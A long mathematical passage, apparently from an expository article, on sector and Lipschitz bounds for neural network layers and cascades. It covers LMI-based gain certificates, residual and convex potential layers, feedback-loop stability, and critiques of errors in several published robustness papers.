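Let Δ₀ be the change in the network's input and Δₗ the change in the output of layer l, so that Δₙ is the change in the network's output. Each layer has to satisfy only a lower limit, Δₗ₋₁ᵀΔₗ ≥ νₗ‖Δₗ₋₁‖² with νₗ > 0. For more than two layers, the theorem then gives

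Δ₀ᵀΔₙ + ρ‖Δₙ‖² ≥ 0, for every ρ > cos(π/(n+1))ⁿ⁺¹ / (ν₁ν₂⋯νₙ).

*A Passivity Measure Of Systems In Cascade Based On Passivity Indices* (Yu and Antsaklis, 2010) had proved the same condition for cascades, which are chains of control systems where each system's output is the next one's input. The condition builds on the secant condition, a stability test for biological feedback loops. *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"* (Sontag, 2005) used a quantity that combines gain and phase to extend that test to passive systems.

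For layers without memory, the cosine has a geometric explanation. If layer l turns the change by an angle θₗ, its inequality becomes ‖Δₗ‖ cos θₗ ≥ νₗ‖Δₗ₋₁‖. Chaining these inequalities from the output back to the input shows that ‖Δ₀‖ is at most ‖Δₙ‖ times the product of all the cosines, divided by the product of all the νₗ. The inner product Δ₀ᵀΔₙ is most negative when every layer turns the change in the same direction by 180°/(n+1). With three layers, this angle is 45° and the numerator is cos⁴ 45° = 0.25. With ten layers the numerator is 0.63, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. The denominator usually matters more. If every νₗ is ½, each further layer doubles the smallest admissible ρ.

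The theorem is sound, but it doesn't limit the gain. In the language of sector indices it gives the network ν = 0 and a negative δ, and a layer or network with a negative δ can amplify without limit. The workshop paper nevertheless derives a gain bound from it:

‖Δₙ‖² ≤ β‖Δ₀‖² / (2(ε − ρ − 1/(2β))).

The designer may choose the positive constant β. The constant ε comes from the theorem's proof, which shows that the inequality still holds after subtracting ε(‖Δ₁‖² + … + ‖Δₙ‖²) for some positive ε. The paper then treats ε as a second free choice, requiring only that the denominator be positive.

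A network of three layers that each double their input is a counterexample to this formula. Each layer satisfies the layer condition with νₗ = 1, so any ρ above 0.25 is admissible. With ρ = 0.3, ε = 1.3 and β = 1, the formula gives ‖Δₙ‖ ≤ ‖Δ₀‖, but the network multiplies every change by eight, including uniform changes of brightness. The error is in letting ε be chosen freely. Layers that multiply by a very large number also satisfy the condition, and for them the inequality with ε subtracted holds only if ε is at most ρ. The denominator is then negative for every β, so the formula never applies.

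### Adding up the layer inequalities

In their main paper, Rahnama and colleagues give each layer both indices and use another result of Yu and Antsaklis. Its derivation repeats at the level of the network what the previous section did with neurons. Each layer in its assigned sector satisfies

sₗ = Δₗ₋₁ᵀΔₗ − δₗ‖Δₗ‖² − νₗ‖Δₗ₋₁‖² ≥ 0,

and the goal is to show that the network satisfies

s = Δ₀ᵀΔₙ − δ‖Δₙ‖² − ν‖Δ₀‖² ≥ 0.

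If s is at least as large as the sum of the sₗ, the goal follows at once. Collecting terms in the difference gives

s − Σsₗ = (ν₁ − ν)‖Δ₀‖² + (δ₁ + ν₂)‖Δ₁‖² + … + (δₙ₋₁ + νₙ)‖Δₙ₋₁‖² + (δₙ − δ)‖Δₙ‖² − Δ₀ᵀΔ₁ − … − Δₙ₋₁ᵀΔₙ + Δ₀ᵀΔₙ.

This is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For three layers the matrix is

B = [ ν₁ − ν, −½, 0, ½ ; −½, δ₁ + ν₂, −½, 0 ; 0, −½, δ₂ + ν₃, −½ ; ½, 0, −½, δ₃ − δ ].

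Both papers write the matrix as −A and require it to be quasi-dominant. This means that, after a suitable positive rescaling, each diagonal entry is greater than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is somewhat stricter than requiring the matrix to have no negative eigenvalue.

The two corner entries of ½ are easy to overlook, but they impose a demanding condition. Setting every change except Δ₀ and Δₙ to zero leaves (ν₁ − ν)‖Δ₀‖² + Δ₀ᵀΔₙ + (δₙ − δ)‖Δₙ‖². This stays non-negative for all vectors only if neither bracket is negative and

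(ν₁ − ν)(δₙ − δ) ≥ ¼.

For the whole network, ν must therefore be well below the first layer's index ν₁, and δ well below the last layer's index δₙ.

Some networks do satisfy the condition. Suppose the first layer multiplies every change by 2, so that δ₁ = 0.25 and ν₁ = 1, and the second multiplies it by 0.5, so that δ₂ = 1 and ν₂ = 0.25. The two layers together leave every change as it was. The condition permits δ = ν = 0.5 for the pair, which are the indices of such a map.

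But the result depends on how the layers divide the scaling. If both layers leave every change as it is, each has δ = ν = ½ and the network is the same map as before, but the corner condition now allows a positive δ only if ν is negative. This happens because the sum gives every layer inequality the same weight. Each sₗ can be multiplied by a positive weight before adding, and with weights of 2 the condition again yields δ = ν = ½. Yu and Antsaklis use such weights in their theorems on a single index but not in their theorem on two indices.

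Aquino and colleagues restate the two-index theorem for neural networks using a matrix A, the negative of B. Its middle entries should therefore be −ν₂ − δ₁, −ν₃ − δ₂ and so on, but they print −ν₂ + δ₁ and repeat the sign error in every later row. For their proof they refer to Yu and Antsaklis, who have the minus sign, as the derivation above requires. For δ₁ = 0.90 and ν₂ = 0.27, the entry should be −1.17, but the printed formula gives +0.63. A higher δ₁ lowers the upper limit on the first layer's gain and should make the theorem's condition easier to satisfy, but with the printed sign it offsets ν₂ instead. The error would affect the trained networks only if the script that chose their layer indices also contains it.

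### The reported configurations fail the condition

Rahnama and colleagues choose indices for one digit classifier. The three layers have (δ, ν) = (0.92, 0.27), (0.78, 0.32) and (1.08, 0.23), and the network is supposed to have δ = 1.0 and ν = 0.24. The diagonal of B is then 0.03, 1.24, 1.01 and 0.08. The paper prints 1.11 for the third entry, but 0.78 + 0.23 is 1.01. Rahnama and colleagues describe B as quasi-dominant and positive definite.

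The matrix is neither positive semidefinite nor quasi-dominant. The product of the corner differences is 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024, about a hundredth of the required 0.25. If Δ₀ is any vector of length 1, Δ₃ is its opposite and the changes in between are zero, the quadratic expression is 0.03 + 0.08 − 1 = −0.89. Quasi-dominance fails because the first row would need a rescaling that makes Δ₀ count at least 16 times as much as Δ₃, while the last row would need one that makes Δ₃ count at least 6 times as much as Δ₀. The paper supports its description with the matrix's spectral and Frobenius norms (the latter is the square root of the sum of the squared entries), but a norm does not determine whether an eigenvalue is negative.

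The procedure in the paper checks that ν < ν₁, that δ < δₙ and that the middle entries exceed 1. It never checks the corners, and the same gap runs through all the other configurations. These cover AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and two versions of ResNet, a network whose blocks add their input to their output. The datasets besides MNIST are CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (large photographs). From the published indices, the products of the corner differences are:

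| Network and dataset | (ν₁ − ν)(δₙ − δ) in each configuration; at least 0.25 needed |
|---|---|
| Three layers, MNIST | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0024 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0005 |
| AlexNet, comparison with uniform norm limits | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.0003, 0.0001 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | −0.0001, −0.0001, −0.0001 |

Rounding can't explain this. The indices are published to two decimals, so each difference is off by at most 0.01, and the largest product could be at most 0.0036. The ImageNet configurations fail even the paper's simpler test, because δ is higher for the whole network than for its last layer.

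Failing a sufficient condition doesn't prove the conclusion false, but in the worked example the conclusion is false, and no other weights could establish it. The assigned indices confine the slopes of the three layers to [0.50, 0.59], [0.62, 0.67] and [0.43, 0.50]. If the layers multiply every change by 0.54, 0.64 and 0.46, each stays inside its sector, and the network multiplies every change by their product, 0.16. That is far outside the sector for δ = 1.0 and ν = 0.24, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

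The analysis so far assumes that each layer is in its assigned sector. As the previous section showed, the training method doesn't ensure this. It only limits the layers' norms, in this example to 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01. If each layer stretches the same coordinate by its full limit and all values stay positive, the network's gain is the product of these limits, 4.37. But the paper's formula for the network, √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ), gives a maximum gain of 1.22. If the limits apply to the squared norms instead, the product of the norms is √4.37 = 2.09, still well above 1.22.

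### Depth, and the first and last layers

This cascade theorem is the basis for two general claims in the paper, that the success of an attack doesn't depend on the network's depth and that the norms of the first and last layers have the largest effect on robustness.

The claim about depth seems to come from the final gain formula, which contains δ and ν for the network but not the number of layers. The number of layers still matters when δ and ν are derived from the individual layers. Under a norm limit of 1.83, which the paper assigns to every layer of one digit classifier, three layers can multiply a change in the input by 6.1 and ten layers by about 420. (If the limit applies to the squared norm, the figures are 2.5 and about 20.) Adding layers does not increase the bound when every layer has a gain of at most 1, but the limits in these experiments are above 1.

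The corners of B do not support the paper's claim about the end layers. The indices ν and δ appear there because Δ₀ and Δₙ are the only changes in the network's own inequality, and they would appear there whatever the layers did. In a ReLU or leaky ReLU network, multiplying the input of an activation function by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the first layer's weights and constants are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights are divided by 10, the network therefore computes the same function and every attack has the same effect, although the first layer's norm is ten times as high. The norm of an end layer thus has no special significance, and the same rescaling works for any other pair of neighbouring layers. The norms matter jointly, and relaxing the middle layers "more freely", as the paper recommends, loosens the product bound as much as relaxing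 the end layers by the same factor.

### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

Both the norm product and the scalar indices treat all directions alike. Ru, Peng and colleagues (2026) consider scalar indices too restrictive for systems with several inputs and outputs, and replace them with matrices in *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices*. The corresponding step for bounding gain is to measure the change in each layer's output with its own matrix.

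Let Xₗ be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and measure the change after layer l by ΔₗᵀXₗΔₗ. If Xₗ is the identity, this is the squared length. If it is diag(¼, 4), the diagonal matrix with these entries, a change in the second coordinate counts sixteen times as much as an equally squared change in the first. Now require of every layer that

ΔₗᵀXₗΔₗ ≤ Δₗ₋₁ᵀXₗ₋₁Δₗ₋₁.

The right side of each of these inequalities is the left side of the one before, so chaining them adds no slack. Setting X₀ = L²I at the input and Xₙ = I at the output gives ‖Δₙ‖² ≤ L²‖Δ₀‖², so L is an upper bound on the network's gain.

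The single-layer LMI from the previous section can verify each link. It suffices to set Q = −Xₗ, S = 0 and R = Xₗ₋₁. For ReLU the condition becomes

[ Λ − Xₗ, −½ΛWₗ ; −½WₗᵀΛ, Xₗ₋₁ ] ⪰ 0,

with a diagonal matrix Λ of non-negative multipliers as before. The theorem of Aquino and colleagues on single layers already allows this choice. Their theorem on whole networks, with S fixed at ½I, does not.

A network with two ReLU layers, W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), and no constants shows the benefit. Both matrices have norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But each layer halves the coordinate that the other doubles, so the output never changes by more than the input. The chain captures this with X₀ = I, X₁ = diag(¼, 4) and X₂ = I. The first layer may double a change in the first coordinate, so X₁ weights its square by ¼. The layer at least halves a change in the second coordinate, so X₁ weights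 that square by 4.

Both links satisfy the LMI. For the first layer, with Λ = diag(½, 8), the condition splits into one two-by-two matrix per coordinate, [¼, −½ ; −½, 1] and [4, −2 ; −2, 1]. For the second layer, Λ = 2I gives [1, −½ ; −½, ¼] and [1, −2 ; −2, 4]. All four matrices have determinant zero and positive diagonal entries, so none has a negative eigenvalue. The chained bound is therefore 1, which is the exact gain because the network passes positive inputs through unchanged.

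The matrices at the two ends need not be multiples of the identity either. Pauli and colleagues choose other matrices to give more weight to some directions of the input perturbation or some classes in the output. They also build convolutional layers whose weights satisfy the chained LMIs by construction.

### One large inequality or many small ones

The best-known method of this family, LipSDP, predates the layer-by-layer form. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after the Lipschitz constant and semidefinite programming. It puts the inequalities for all neurons of a network into a single LMI and searches for the smallest L that satisfies it, with L² and the multipliers as unknowns.

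In its original form LipSDP also allowed multipliers that link pairs of neurons, and these rest on the faulty lemma described in the previous section. The consequences can be severe, as a network with one input and two hidden neurons shows:

y = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

Raising u from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1, so the gain is at least 1. The two neurons have the same weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The faulty lemma implies that their outputs also change by the same amount, so the two terms of y would cancel. With a large enough linking multiplier, the LMI therefore holds with L = 0, which would mean that the output never changes. A bound that is too low is worse than a loose one because it certifies robustness the network doesn't have.

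Restricting the multipliers to a diagonal matrix, with one for each neuron, removes the error. For this network the corrected LMI gives a bound of 1, which is exact, while the norm product is √2 × √2 = 2. The corrected bound can be loose, though. Without the shift, the network is y = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u), whose output is always zero. The bound is still 1, because the LMI contains the weights but not the constants and must therefore cover both networks. Some of the additional inequalities for ReLU that Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe could tighten such bounds without relying on the faulty lemma.

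The single LMI grows with the whole network. Aquino and colleagues consider it tractable only for shallow ones. Most of its matrix is empty, however, since each layer's change appears together only with those of its neighbours. One can therefore eliminate Δ₀ by completing the square, then Δ₁, and so on to the end. What remains after each step is exactly a matrix Xₗ of the chain:

Xₗ = Λ − ¼ΛWₗXₗ₋₁⁻¹WₗᵀΛ.

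So for given multipliers, the chain gives the same bound as the single LMI. Control theorists had used the same idea for other purposes. *Sequential Synthesis of Distributed Controllers* (2019) describes a passivity test for cascades. Each subsystem carries out its part of the test using only its own dynamics, its coupling to the preceding subsystem and a "messenger matrix" received from that subsystem.

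Replacing the single LMI with one per layer can greatly reduce computation. Factorising a full matrix with N rows, the basic operation in most semidefinite solvers, takes on the order of N³ steps. For 50 layers of 100 neurons, the single LMI has about 5,000 rows, so one factorisation takes on the order of 10¹¹ steps. This is about 2,500 times the 5 × 10⁷ steps needed to factorise 50 matrices of 100 rows each. A solver that exploits the empty blocks in the larger matrix would narrow this difference.

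Splitting the problem does raise the question of how to choose the multipliers. The best values for one layer depend on the layers after it, and a method that fixes them one layer at a time may choose badly. The quickest choice needs no solver at all. Start with X₀ = I, let K = WₗXₗ₋₁⁻¹Wₗᵀ, and let k be the largest eigenvalue of K. If every multiplier equals 2/k, the formula above becomes

Xₗ = (2/k)I − K/k².

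At the last layer, √k bounds the network's gain. Replacing each Xₗ with (1/k)I, which is never larger than Xₗ, gives the norm product, so √k is always at least as tight a bound as that product.

In the example with W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), the shortcut gives k = 4 and X₁ = diag(0.25, 0.484) after the first layer, and a final bound of 2.87. This improves on the product bound of 4 but is still far from the 1 that well-chosen multipliers achieve. With equal multipliers, the calculation underestimates how much the first layer shrinks the second coordinate, which W₂ then doubles.

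A chained gain bound can also provide a sector for the whole network, which the scalar cascade condition failed to do in the reported networks. Pauli and colleagues point out that a network of the form f(u) = μu + N(u), which adds a multiple of its input to the output of a stack N, satisfies ΔuᵀΔf ≥ 0 if the gain of N is below μ. A slightly stronger result follows from the definition of the sector. If g is an upper bound on the gain of N, then Δf lies within g‖Δu‖ of μΔu, so f is in the sector [μ − g, μ + g]. The input and output must have the same number of entries, which excludes most classifiers, but g already accounts for all the turning inside the stack.

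## What does a sector say that a single limit on amplification does not?

A gain limit restricts only the length of the output change, while a sector also restricts its direction. This extra information is useless if the next step uses only the length. It matters when the network adds a layer's input to its output, when the input has to remain recoverable from the output, or when a loop feeds the output back as input.

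### Adding the input back

A block in a residual network computes y = u + F(u). Its layers, called the residual branch, compute F(u), and a skip connection adds the block's input u to the result. A change Δu in the input changes the output by Δy = Δu + ΔF, so the skip connection shifts the ball of allowed changes by Δu without changing its size. If the branch is in the sector [a, b], the block is therefore in the sector [1+a, 1+b].

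Two branches with the same gain can behave very differently after this shift. If we know only that a branch has a gain of at most 0.5, the rule at the end of the previous section puts the block in [0.5, 1.5], and twenty such blocks could multiply a change by about 3,300. If we also know that the branch lies in [−0.5, 0], the block lies in [0.5, 1], and no number of such blocks can enlarge a change.

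Rahnama and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that skip connections make a network less robust. They write down the sector expression of the whole block, with indices δ and ν, and replace Δy with Δu + ΔF. Dividing by 1 − 2δ turns the result into the sector expression of the branch, with indices

δ′ = δ/(1 − 2δ) and ν′ = (ν + δ − 1)/(1 − 2δ).

For δ below ½ this algebra is correct, and it is the same shift by one in different notation. (The surrounding text prints the formula for ν′ twice, once labelled as δ′.) But the text then swaps the two pairs, assigning δ and ν to the branch and δ′ and ν′ to the block. It requires 0 < δ < ½ and ν + δ > 1 so that δ′ and ν′ are positive, and presents these as stricter conditions, which would limit the weights more tightly.

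The conditions require amplification. Let A and B be the slopes corresponding to δ and ν. Then δ < ½ means that A + B exceeds 2, and ν + δ > 1 means that (A − 1)(B − 1) is positive. Together, these conditions put both slopes above 1. With δ = 0.2 and ν = 1, for example, the slopes are 1.38 and 3.62. If the indices describe the block, as in the algebra, the block must lengthen every input change by at least 38 per cent. If they describe the branch, as in the text, the block lies in the sector [2.38, 4.62].

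The conditions also do not tighten the limit on the weights. The paper's formula, 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ, gives a limit of 35 for these indices and more than 6 for any pair that meets the conditions. The middle layer of the digit classifier in the worked example has a lower limit, 2.46.

The remaining argument is informal and says that a perturbation passes through the skip connection to the block's output. This is true, but the branch can add to the perturbation or cancel it. If one knows only that the branch has gain L, the best bound on the block's gain is 1 + L, so the skip connection raises the bound by 1. The experiments don't settle whether skip connections make a network more sensitive to perturbations, because they use a different dataset for each architecture and don't compare any network with and without its skip connections.

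### A block that cannot amplify

A branch can also be built so that it always works against the input change. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, propose the convex potential layer,

y = u − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀφ(Wu + h),

where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. For a given pair of inputs, the output of neuron j changes by dⱼ times the change in its input, with dⱼ between 0 and 1. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. The branch then changes by −2KΔu, where

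K = WᵀDW/‖W‖².

The matrix K is symmetric, and ΔuᵀKΔu is the sum of dⱼ(WΔu)ⱼ², divided by ‖W‖². That sum is at least zero and at most ‖WΔu‖², so the eigenvalues of K lie between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of −2K therefore lie between −2 and 0.

A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between a and b lies in the sector [a, b], because subtracting the midpoint c = (a + b)/2 from every eigenvalue leaves numbers of magnitude at most r = (b − a)/2. The branch is therefore in the sector [−2, 0]. Adding the skip connection shifts the sector to [−1, 1], so the block has gain at most 1.

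Norms alone give a much looser bound. The branch contains W, φ and Wᵀ, with gains ‖W‖, 1 and ‖W‖, and the factor 2/‖W‖², so its gain is at most 2 and the bound for the block is 3. Over twenty blocks, that allows amplification by 3.5 billion, although the true limit is 1. The norm calculation doesn't use the fact that the second matrix is the transpose of the first and enters with a minus sign. With a plus sign, the norms would be the same, but the block could triple a change.

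Meunier and colleagues reach the result differently. The expression Wᵀφ(Wu + h) is the gradient of a convex function, and the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Because the gradient changes at a rate of at most ‖W‖², steps of up to 2/‖W‖² never move two points further apart.

They also consider branches of the form Au with a skew-symmetric matrix A, for which AΔu is always perpendicular to Δu. Such a branch never points outward, so one might expect the block to be harmless. But by Pythagoras

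‖Δu + AΔu‖² = ‖Δu‖² + ‖AΔu‖²,

and the block lengthens every change that A doesn't send to zero. In sector terms, AΔu lies outside the ball for [−2, 0], which touches the perpendicular direction only at the origin. A negative or zero inner product is thus too weak a condition on a branch. To keep the length constant, they replace the simple step with (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2), which is a rotation.

### Keeping inputs apart

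The lower slope also says something about small output changes. If a is positive, every vector in the ball has length at least (c − r)‖Δu‖, which equals a‖Δu‖. Together with the upper slope this gives

a‖Δu‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ b‖Δu‖.

A map with positive lower and upper limits on its amplification is bi-Lipschitz. Two different inputs can't share an output, and an error in the output corresponds to an error in the input at most 1/a times as large, where a is the lower limit.

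A sector with positive a also implies ΔuᵀΔy ≥ a‖Δu‖², which makes the map strongly monotone. This is a stronger property than the lower limit on length. For example, the map that reverses the sign of every number preserves all lengths, but the inner product of its input and output changes is negative for every nonzero change. Stacking layers can destroy this property. The two 50-degree rotations from the previous section are each strongly monotone, but their composition is not. The composition is still invertible, because lower limits on length multiply as gains do. A layer with lower slope 0.5 followed by one with 0.8 keeps any two inputs at least 0.4 times as far apart as they were, however much the layers rotate the difference between them.

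If input and output have the same number of entries, a simple iteration recovers the input from the output. To solve f(u) = y, start anywhere and repeatedly replace u with

u − (f(u) − y)/c.

The map u − f(u)/c has gain at most r/c, which is below 1 exactly when a is positive. For a layer in the sector [0.5, 1.5], each step at least halves the distance to the solution, so ten steps reduce it by a factor of at least a thousand. Invertible residual networks consist of residual blocks whose branch F has gain L < 1. The sector of such a block is [1 − L, 1 + L], so c is 1 and the iteration becomes u ← y − F(u).

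The convex potential layer as published is not invertible in general. With one input, W = 1, no constant and ReLU, it computes u − 2 ReLU(u) = −|u|, which sends 1 and −1 to the same output. Replacing the factor 2 with a smaller number s changes the block's sector to [1 − s, 1]:

| Factor s | Sector of the block | Bound on gain | Can two inputs share an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1] | 1 | no |
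| 1 | [0, 1] | 1 | yes |
| 2 | [−1, 1] | 1 | yes |
| 2.5 | [−1.5, 1] | 1.5 | yes |

The first three rows have the same gain bound, so a gain limit can't tell them apart.

The differential equation behind these layers never merges two inputs. Meunier and colleagues consider a flow dx/dt = F(x). If the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of F's matrix of derivatives stay between μ and λ, the distance between two trajectories after time t is between e^(μt) and e^(λt) times the starting distance. With μ = −2, λ = 0 and t = 1, at least 13.5 per cent of the distance remains. Inputs merge in the layer because it replaces the continuous flow with one large step.

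### Changes that the network ignores

An ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the network's prediction without changing the meaning of the image. An invariance-based adversarial example does the opposite, changing the meaning while the output stays the same. No upper limit on gain can exclude this, because a network that gives every image the same scores has zero gain and so satisfies any such limit.

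A large change to the input can easily leave the output of the digit classifier from the earlier sections unchanged. Its first weight matrix maps 784 pixels to 50 neurons. The change that turns an image of a seven into an image of a three can be split into a part that the matrix sends to zero and a remainder that affects the matrix's output. Adding only the first part to the seven leaves every neuron in the network unchanged. If the 50 rows of the matrix pointed in random directions, this part would account for an average of 734/784, or 94 per cent, of the squared length of the full change. The new image would then be only about a quarter as far from the three as the original seven was, but it would receive exactly the same scores as the seven.

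A trained matrix responds more strongly than a random one to the strokes that separate a three from a seven, so the detectable remainder would probably be larger. Some pixels might also fall outside the permitted range. The calculation shows how much room a dimension-reducing layer leaves for such images, but not how many of them a person would read as a three.

A designer who lowers a network's gain to get a very strong robustness guarantee may guarantee errors as well as correct answers. Suppose a method proves that the prediction for an image stays constant within distance R. If another image within that distance shows a different digit, the network must give both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one. A larger R can cover more such pairs.

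A positive lower slope in a layer that keeps the dimension guarantees that a large change in the input produces a proportionate change in the output, so the change is still available to later layers. It does not guarantee that the predicted class changes, because later layers may not use that information, and the same class can keep the highest score even when every score changes. The classifier as a whole can't have a positive lower slope because it reduces the dimension.

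### Feedback loops

The iteration for inverting a layer is a feedback loop, since each step feeds the layer's output back into its input. The sector bound shows that the iteration converges. The same argument applies when the network controls a machine in a feedback loop.

Suppose a controller corrects a plant's state x at every step, so that the next state is x − f(x). If f lies in the sector [0.5, 1.5], the map from one state to the next lies in the sector [−0.5, 0.5], so the distance between any two trajectories at least halves at each step.

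If we know only that f has a gain of at most 1.5, we can't draw this conclusion. The controller could be f(x) = −1.5x, which multiplies the state by 2.5 at each step. Even with a limit of 0.01, the controller could be f(x) = −0.01x, and the state would grow by one per cent per step. No positive limit on gain is enough to prove that this loop is stable, because stability requires a correction in the right direction, which a gain limit doesn't guarantee.

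Zames's two conditions, which the first section introduced, separate in just this way. His gain condition requires the gains around the loop to multiply to less than one, where gain now compares whole signals over time. The plant adds up all past corrections, so a constant correction produces an ever larger state and the plant's gain is infinite. His condition for conic parts can be understood as moving the centre line of the cone from one part of the loop to the other. Write f(x) = cx + e(x), where e has gain at most r. The next state becomes

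(1 − c)x − e(x).

For the sector [0.5, 1.5], c is 1 and r is 0.5. The first term vanishes, and the rest of the plant only delays e and reverses its sign, so it has gain 1. The product of the gains is 0.5, so the loop is stable. For other sectors, the same calculation gives the condition a > 0 and b < 2.

The term that couples input and output plays a similar part in designing a controller. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train networks to represent a stored energy V(x) for a plant and three matrices Q, S and R that may depend on the state. An automated solver then checks that V never rises faster than

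xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu,

where u is now the control signal, and returns a counterexample for further training if it does. The control u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx makes this limit as low as possible. If the limit is then negative everywhere except at the resting point, the control stabilises the plant, along with any other plant that satisfies the same inequality. With S = 0, the inequality would contain only the sizes of state and control, and the formula would give u = 0. It could then confirm only that a plant is stable without any control.

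For a network with many neurons, the usual method combines their sector inequalities with an energy-like function xᵀPx of the plant's state. The function must fall at every step for all neuron outputs that the inequalities allow. Because the plant's state changes over time, this is Lyapunov's method in its ordinary sense. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies it to the frequency of small local power grids. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) extends it to networks whose neurons depend on one another through an equation. Its conditions are LMIs when the controller and rate of decay are fixed, but choosing the controller at the same time makes the problem non-convex.

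The sectors can be narrower if the signals stay in a known range. Between −1 and 1, the ratio of tanh's output to its input is at least 0.76, so its sector measured from zero narrows from [0, 1] to [0.76, 1]. The slope between two arbitrary points in that range can be as low as 0.42, so a sector that bounds differences narrows only to [0.42, 1]. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) uses such local sectors, layer by layer, to derive a single sector for the whole network.

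### How much the extra information is worth in a loop

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) simulate one spacecraft docking with another. A conventional linear controller sets the thrust, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The thrusters may deviate from their commanded force by up to 5 per cent. They ask how strongly a disturbance in the thrust can affect the craft's relative position and velocity.

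Putting the slope inequalities of all neurons in one LMI gives a bound of 1.15 on this gain. If the analysis first reduces the network to a single Lipschitz bound, the bound on the gain is looser, between 1.79 and 2.10, depending on how the Lipschitz bound is computed. Both analyses prove that any two trajectories converge, so keeping the neurons' separate inequalities tightens the bound on the gain here but isn't needed to prove stability.

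An intermediate method replaces the Lipschitz bound with the general quadratic inequality from the first section and leaves all three matrices free. This lowers the best bound from 1.79 to 1.23. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the matrix that couples input and output from the effects of the other two, so knowledge of direction may not account for all of the improvement.

The intermediate method matters because the full LMI soon becomes too large to solve as layers are added. In two synthetic examples with 50 neurons per layer, a laptop with 16 GB of memory could solve it for 60 layers but not for 80. At 5,000 layers the intermediate method still gave bounds of 6.92 and 7.72, compared with 7.61 and 10.29 for the best results from a Lipschitz bound alone.

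Convergence in this sense means that two trajectories approach each other, but both can keep moving. Wang, Seiler and colleagues construct a time-varying loop in which this happens. If one trajectory settles at a point, all the others settle there too.

A guarantee based on sector inequalities is also more conservative than one based on the actual network, because it must hold for every activation function in the sector. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses sector inequalities only for the unknown parts of a plant. For the known parts, including the controller, a program divides the set of states into small regions and bounds the true functions on each. The resulting certified regions are up to 78 times as large as those of an LMI method derived for comparison. But the factor of 78 overstates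 the conservatism due to the sector inequalities alone, because the LMI method is also restricted to a quadratic energy function, while the paper's main method trains the energy function and the controller together.

### When a classifier needs the lower slope

For an image classifier, a sector is probably most useful in the residual block, where the lower slope of the branch can determine whether the block's bound is 1 or 3. The designer can build the required sector into the weights. The block's own lower slope does not have to be positive for the bound to be 1, and in convex potential layers it is −1.

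A positive lower slope in the blocks can also help with training, which adjusts the weights by passing a gradient backwards through the layers. A layer whose input and output have the same dimension multiplies the gradient's length by at least its lower slope. After twenty such layers in [0.9, 1], at least 12 per cent of the length remains. A lower slope of zero gives no guarantee that any of it remains. However, each layer in [0.9, 1] stays within about 5 per cent of a fixed multiple of its input, so the network needs many of them to compute anything complicated.

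Near the output, the same property is a drawback, because a sector applies the same lower slope to every change in the input. Raising that slope preserves the difference between a handwritten seven and a three, but it equally preserves differences in pen thickness, which a classifier has to discard before it assigns a label.

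## How is a network trained to respect the bounds?

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. At each update, a program computes how the loss changes with every weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. These updates often raise the gain of the layers, because larger differences between class scores usually lower the loss. Remedies range from discouraging large gains to calculating the weights from other numbers in a way that always satisfies the bound, whatever values those numbers take.

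### The Lyapunov recipe

Rahnama and colleagues control each layer through its spectral norm. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose sector indices δ and ν for the whole network.
2. Choose indices δₗ > 0 and νₗ for each layer, with δₗνₗ at most 1/4.
3. Convert each pair into a limit βₗ = 1/δₗ² + 2|νₗ|/δₗ.
4. Train the network while keeping the estimated spectral norm of each weight matrix Wₗ at or below βₗ.

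For the digit classifier with δ = 1.0 and ν = 0.24, they begin with the last layer. They set δ₃ to 1.08, just above the network's δ. The product rule then keeps ν₃ below 0.231, so they take 0.23, which gives a limit of 1.28. In the first layer, they set ν₁ to 0.27, just above the network's ν, and choose δ₁ = 0.92, for a limit of 1.77. The middle layer must satisfy δ₁ + ν₂ > 1 and δ₂ + ν₃ > 1, so they choose δ₂ = 0.78 and ν₂ = 0.32, for a limit of 2.46. Finally, they use cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data, to select training limits of 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01. The last value is well below the formula's 1.28, so it depends more on the data than on the indices.

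As earlier sections showed, these limits cap each layer's norm but don't ensure that the layers lie in their sectors or that the network has its indices. Using Aquino and colleagues' limit in step 3 would put ReLU layers in their sectors, but only when νₗ is below −½.

Some of the limits in the experiments don't follow from the formula either. For the first layer of the three ImageNet networks, the formula and the published settings compare as follows:

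| δ₁, ν₁ | Limit from the formula | Limit used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.29 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 0.93, 0.27 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| 0.99, 0.25 | 1.53 | 2.52 |

The limit should tighten from the top of the table to the bottom, but the limit used in training loosens. The same happens in the last layers of these networks. In two AlexNet configurations, the last layer's limit is also higher than the value the formula gives (3.14 instead of 2.14, and 2.81 instead of 1.83).

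### Power iteration

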